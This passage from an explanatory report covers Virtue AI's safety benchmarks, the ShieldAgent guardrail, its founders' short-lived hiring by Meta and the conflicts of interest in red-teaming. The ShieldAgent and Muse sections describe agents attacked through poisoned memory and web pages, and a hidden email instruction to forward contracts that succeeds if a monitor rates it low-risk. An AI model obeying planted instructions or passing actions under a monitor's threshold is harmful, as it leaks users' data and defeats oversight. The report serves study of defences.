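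AIR-Bench also built directly on the fine-tuning paper, which had graded answers using the same instructions for every kind of harm and reached a kappa of 0.69. AIR-Bench raised this to 0.86 by giving the grader separate instructions for each category.

Two other AIR-Bench authors, Yu Yang and Minzhou Pan, were also affiliated with both Virtue AI and a university. The company hired experienced managers only later. Daniel Le, who had been chief financial officer of the data company dbt Labs, took the same job at Virtue AI in early 2026. Sohaib Shaikh joined from the software company C3 AI in April as head of sales. Both dates come from a later company announcement, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. In it, the company also claims 600% growth in a year but doesn't give the starting figure or say what grew.

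### ShieldAgent: checking what an agent does

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) introduced a guardrail that checks an agent's actions against written rules in two stages. Most guardrails instead classify text as harmful or harmless.

Before the agent starts work, GPT-4o turns policy documents into short logical rules, such as "if a file is confidential, don't send it outside the firm". It rewrites vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rest by the action they concern. Each rule r gets a weight θ_r, which the system learns from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues used weights because treating every rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms.

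When the agent is about to act, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that action and uses various tools to establish the facts, for instance whether the file is confidential. It then compares two possibilities, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each is

P = (1/Z) · exp( sum of θ_r over the rules that are kept )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

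P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

and the user sets the threshold ε, higher for more sensitive work. Suppose one rule applies, with a weight of 2, and forwarding the contracts would break it. Acting then scores exp(0) = 1 and not acting scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which gives probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so with a threshold near zero ShieldAgent blocks the email and reports the broken rule.

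Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,110 recorded cases in which a web agent broke a policy under attack, as well as on safe behaviour. Some attacks tampered with the agent's memory and others with the web pages it visited. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack.

| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4o directly | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
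| Ask GPT-4o about each rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

The paper's abstract reports an 11.3% improvement over earlier methods, which matches ShieldAgent's relative gain over the rule-by-rule method. GuardAgent did slightly better than the rule-by-rule method on average, and ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent by about 8 percentage points. That is still a clear improvement, and ShieldAgent also raised fewer false alarms and took about half the time.

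ShieldAgent's results were more modest when it supervised a working agent. In tests on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent on its own followed policy in 22.8% of the tasks it completed. With ShieldAgent's feedback, it did so in 50.7%, so about half still involved a violation.

Virtue AI helped fund the research, and ShieldAgent, like AgentSuite, checks sequences of actions against a customer's policies. But there is no public statement that AgentSuite uses ShieldAgent. The published version took about half a minute per case, thousands of times longer than the delay Virtue AI claims for its gateway. Even allowing for cases with many steps, the gateway can't be running the full procedure. The company may have adopted the general approach or a much faster version.

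### Customers, AI laboratories and NIST

Uber gave the most specific account of how it used Virtue AI's software. In the April 2025 announcement, an Uber product manager said the company was working with Virtue AI on content safety guardrails for its generative AI applications. In January 2026, Virtue AI reused part of Glean's statement from the year before and added one from the investment firm AllianceBernstein, whose AI chief praised the collaboration for helping his firm "stay ahead of emerging threats".

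Virtue AI named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia as customers in January 2026. In March it wrote that OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic trusted it. 雷峰网 reported that the company had worked with leading AI laboratories on safety evaluations of models and agents, but the company's announcements don't include the names of the models it tested or any results. The laboratories could have bought anything from a small trial to regular testing before each release. AIR-Bench included results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the researchers could run it without either company's involvement.

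The announcements of 2025 and early 2026 say even less about government work. They don't mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes guidance on managing AI risks, so they provide no evidence that the company worked with it. They mention the National Security Agency only because it had honoured DecodingTrust.

### Song's benchmarks at Berkeley

While the company was selling protection against agents' mistakes, Song's group at Berkeley was measuring how well agents could reproduce security flaws. *CyberGym* (2025) tests them on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's code, and must write a test that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of agent and model in the paper succeeded only about 20% of the time, though newer models may do better. The work also uncovered 34 previously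 unknown flaws and 18 incomplete repairs.

A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers both finding and repairing flaws. The researchers included repairs so that the benchmark would help defenders as well as measure attack skills, although they accept that the same abilities could help attackers.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), on which Song is the last author, went beyond security to test AI agents on professional work in general. More than 250 specialists contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. By June 2026 the collection had 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though 323 still needed a final quality check. In one task, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, cutting out the animal frame by frame and matching the colours. The agent works on a virtual computer with the usual professional software,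 and a program compares its files with the specialist's. Only 150 instances are public, so that developers can't train their models on the rest.

The best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed under 10% of the hardest tasks and fewer than half of the easiest. The systems tested averaged below 1% on the hardest tasks. The best system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work. These results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

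Sun and colleagues observe that AI systems keep beating benchmarks without much visible effect on the economy, which they call "largely an evaluation problem". They argue that developers improve what they can measure, and until now had no good measure of long professional tasks. Their results also support the simpler explanation that agents couldn't yet do most of the difficult work. Both explanations could be true, since a lack of good tests could be one reason for slow progress. But the exam includes only tasks whose results a program can check, such as "reproduce this existing game". It leaves out tasks like "design a game with monsters", which are closer to much valuable work.

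Song made the same case publicly in late June 2026, just after joining Meta. In *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, Hale (2026) reported that she wanted agents to be "economically valuable" and said the goal was not to replace people. In *Meta's New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value*, Jungco (2026) summarised her position as a demand that agents show they can complete useful work in the real world.

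Li was more concerned with control. When Virtue AI launched AgentSuite, she said that companies were already adopting agents and that the question was whether they had "visibility and control" over what the agents could do. In 雷峰网's account, she compares an agent to a "digital employee" whose employer has to decide how to bring it in, what it may open, who supervises it and how to remove it. An agent could meet Song's standard but not Li's, because Agents' Last Exam mainly grades the finished files, and an agent could pass a task after opening records it had no permission to read.

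## The move to Meta and its end, June to December 2026

Song was already working for Meta, which planned to offer an agent to the public, when she made that case for useful agents. On 25 June 2026, Axios reported on an internal Meta post announcing that Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of Virtue AI's team were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. The reason given in the post was that Meta was building "increasingly capable agents" for billions of people and had to keep them safe and reliable. The terms of the arrangement remained undisclosed.

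Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. This probably put Li and Song closer to Meta's products and Koyejo closer to long-term research, though nobody seems to have published a description of their duties. Song became vice president of AI research. The headline of Jungco's article called her Meta's "AI research chief", which overstates her role, since she reported to Friedman and Fergus headed FAIR.

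Khalid (2026), in Time's *Sanmi Koyejo*, expected Koyejo to play "a crucial role" in shaping FAIR, whose workforce Meta had cut substantially the previous autumn. Koyejo told Time that a hospital or a regulator should be able to ask whether a test result means anything in its own setting, and get an answer "with an error bar". For example, a hospital told that an assistant answers 95% of benchmark questions correctly would also need to know how far off that figure could be for its own patients. He pointed out that clinical trials already have something similar in biomarkers, measurable signs such as blood pressure that researchers have established as predictors. These ideas continued his Stanford work on what test scores measure.

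### Hiring a team or buying a company

A company that buys another takes over its shares or its assets. It normally gets the software, the customer contracts and many of the obligations, and it pays the investors for what they owned. A company that only hires a team signs employment contracts with its members. Their old firm keeps its software and customers, but has to serve those customers without the staff who left. In some deals, the new employer hires the team and also pays to license the old firm's technology, so the old firm's investors recover some of their money.

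Meta hired people from Virtue AI rather than buying the company, so any contract with a customer such as Uber presumably stayed with Virtue AI, which had just lost its chief executive. If Meta had bought the company outright, Uber would have been dealing with Meta.

Axios described the move as the hiring of a team "as opposed to an entire company" and cited an earlier example, Meta's March 2026 hiring of the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build agents. 雷峰网 called the deal an acquisition in its headline but wrote in the article that its form was closer to the "team acquisition" common in Silicon Valley, so the two accounts differ mostly in wording.

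It isn't public whether Meta paid Virtue AI or its investors, or whether it acquired any rights to the software.

### Why Meta wanted the team, and why the team agreed

Meta was already a customer. According to 雷峰网, the two companies began with a strategic partnership in which Virtue AI had to show Meta, which had its own model, product and safety teams, that its products worked. After using the products for some time, Meta became interested in the people who had built them. It wanted their wider knowledge of AI safety for the personal agents it was developing, which would learn users' preferences and carry out tasks for them.

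Other companies had also expressed interest, though 雷峰网 doesn't name them. The team reportedly chose Meta because its product plans and safety needs best matched what Virtue AI had learned, and because of where in the organisation the team would sit. Before deciding, they had asked whether they would keep their freedom to do research, whether the team would stay together, and what would happen to the products and existing customers. They also wanted to know whether they could influence Meta's core systems or would have only a marginal role. The article tells the story largely from Li's side. It is good evidence of what the team hoped for, but it appeared on 14 July, less than three weeks after the news of the hiring, which was too early to show whether Meta met those hopes.

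Meta had another reason to hire security specialists that month, because the US government had just restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of concern that people could use them for cyberattacks. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, expected the new staff to make Meta's systems more resistant to attack and to reassure businesses considering using those systems. 机器之心 added that Meta wanted to put AI into products with billions of users while continuing to release open models. It argued that to do both, Meta would have to convince regulators and the public that its models could withstand misuse.

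### Muse, the agent Meta was building

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Muse's design shows that Meta was working on the same problem as Virtue AI's AgentSuite. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can propose an action, but a component called Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period.

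In the invoice example, an assistant with permission only to read email could not follow the hidden instruction to forward the contracts. An assistant that could also send email would be harder to protect, because Sentinel would have to flag the message as sensitive and the worker would have to read the request before approving it. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them by reflex. Muse therefore requests approval for more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. The attack would succeed if Sentinel classed the email as one of these lower-risk actions.

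There is no public evidence that the founders worked on Sentinel, though it resembles the gateway that Virtue AI was selling. They had been at Meta for about eleven weeks when Muse came out, and Axios called Muse "long-planned", so much of the design may have existed before they arrived.

### The end of the arrangement

On 2 October, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. He attributed this to clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said, adding that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and the risks of the most advanced models.

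Gold wrote that the departures came four months after the team joined, but the period from 25 June to 2 October is 99 days, or three months and a week. A report the next day on the South Korean site iNews24, 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* ("Meta dismisses AI safety experts three months after hiring them"), put it at just over three months. The employees' actual first and last days at Meta aren't public.

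"Clashing work styles" could mean anything from a dispute about how quickly to release products to friction between managers. The team had worried beforehand about research freedom and its influence on core systems. Either issue could have caused trouble, but no published evidence connects them with the ending. An employer also has good reason to choose a bland explanation, whatever happened. Li, Song and Koyejo do not appear to have given their own account in public by early December, so the only account is Meta's, which contains no accusation of wrongdoing against any of them.

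Gold took the departures as a sign that Meta was still working out its AI safety strategy while people in Washington called for new regulation. 전 noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted developers rather than outside regulators to decide how fast AI development should go. Zuckerberg's position isn't evidence that the Virtue AI team disagreed with him or that such a disagreement ended the arrangement.

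Others were leaving Meta's AI staff at about the same time. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on 9 September that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse and a new family of models. His departure has no known link to the Virtue AI team's.

### Where the founders and Yi Zeng are now

Stone spoke about the former Virtue AI employees as a group. That would include the three founders Meta hired, although no list of who left seems to be public. None of them appears to have announced a new job since.

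| Person | Hired by Meta in June 2026? | Latest evidence of a university post |
|---|---|---|
| Bo Li | Yes | Undated pages (Illinois and Chicago) |
| Dawn Song | Yes | Berkeley, 3 October 2026 |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Yes | Stanford, 27 August 2026 |
| Carlos Guestrin | Not named | Stanford, 2025–26 academic year |
| Yi Zeng | Not named | None found after his doctorate in May 2025 |

Song almost certainly kept her Berkeley professorship while she was at Meta. A speaker list in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from 12 August, gives both jobs, and the centre was well placed to know whether she was still on the faculty. 전 still described her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of Berkeley RDI the day after the split became public. Neither source shows whether she took leave or reduced her hours.

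Koyejo also seems to have kept his Stanford post. Time's profile, published while he was at Meta, called him the director of his Stanford laboratory. His home page doesn't mention Meta, but it is undated, so he may have written it before June or after October.

Li's position is the least certain, as it was before the move. Schmidt Sciences and the University of Illinois list her as an associate professor at Illinois, but their pages are undated, so they don't show whether she returned to teaching in the autumn, went back to Virtue AI or did something else.

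Guestrin was the only founder whom Meta was not reported to have hired, and nothing suggests that he ever left Stanford. There was no announcement that he took over Virtue AI, and his Stanford duties would have left him little time to run it.

It isn't known whether Yi Zeng, the first-named author of AIR-Bench, was still at Virtue AI in June 2026. If he was, he may have stayed or been among the unnamed staff who moved to Meta. His current employer isn't on public record either.

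### What was left of Virtue AI

The company stayed in business after its founders left for Meta. It announced a "leadership transition" meant to "drive its mission forward", presumably because Li had left. The finance and sales chiefs who had joined earlier in 2026 could help keep the company running, but neither could replace the research leadership that investors had backed.

The number of people who went to Meta isn't public, so it's unclear how much of the technical staff remained. If five people left a staff of 50, the size planned for the end of 2025, the company could probably have kept its products up to date. If most of the researchers left, it would have struggled to keep VirtueRed's attacks current, because attackers keep finding new methods.

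There is no known announcement that VirtueRed, VirtueGuard or AgentSuite has been withdrawn, and no customer seems to have said publicly whether it stayed or left. It is also unclear whether Meta used the products during the three months or afterwards. Virtue AI has not said whether any of the people Meta let go have returned.

### When the testers join a customer

A red-teaming company learns where its customers' systems are weak, which customers would not normally share with a competitor. As of April 2026, *Jingyang Zhang (张静阳)*, the home page of a Virtue AI research scientist, described Zhang's work leading safety evaluations and red teaming of real business agents for large companies and "frontier labs", the developers of the most advanced models. The work included "actionable failure analysis", which means finding out why a system failed in enough detail for its developers to fix it.

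Virtue AI had named OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors of Meta, among its customers. When Li, Song and Koyejo joined Meta, they may have known about weaknesses at both rivals. Gold also reported that Virtue AI had earlier worked for the US standards agency NIST, reportedly on AI security, which the company's announcements up to early 2026 hadn't mentioned.

Confidentiality agreements usually forbid a former supplier to pass on a client's secrets, and there is no sign that anyone at Virtue AI did so. But testers still remember which kinds of attack tend to work. A tester who has seen three agents fail in the same way will look for that fault in the fourth. This knowledge is general expertise as much as it is any one client's secret, and it is a large part of why a company would want to hire the tester.

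A second concern is whether customers can trust the test results. Virtue AI sold "third-party" reports, whose value depends on the tester having no stake in the outcome. If the founders kept their shares while working for Meta, a Virtue AI report on a Meta product would have come from a company partly owned by Meta staff, and a report on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would have come from a company partly owned by a competitor's staff. What happened to the shares isn't public.

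The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002, bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year. No comparable rule seems to cover companies that test AI.

According to 雷峰网's article, AI developers benefit from having both internal and external red teams. An internal team can work on a model throughout training and product design, while an external team gives an independent view before important releases and finds what the internal team has missed. By hiring Virtue AI's leaders, Meta gained experienced people for internal testing but weakened a supplier that could provide external testing. Virtue AI's other customers lost some of their external testers' expertise without gaining an internal team.

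The end of the arrangement raised the same problem for Meta, because the people who left in October may know about weaknesses in its agents and a rival could hire them next. None of the companies involved appears to have publicly explained how it handled these conflicts, and no customer or outside critic seems to have pressed them to.
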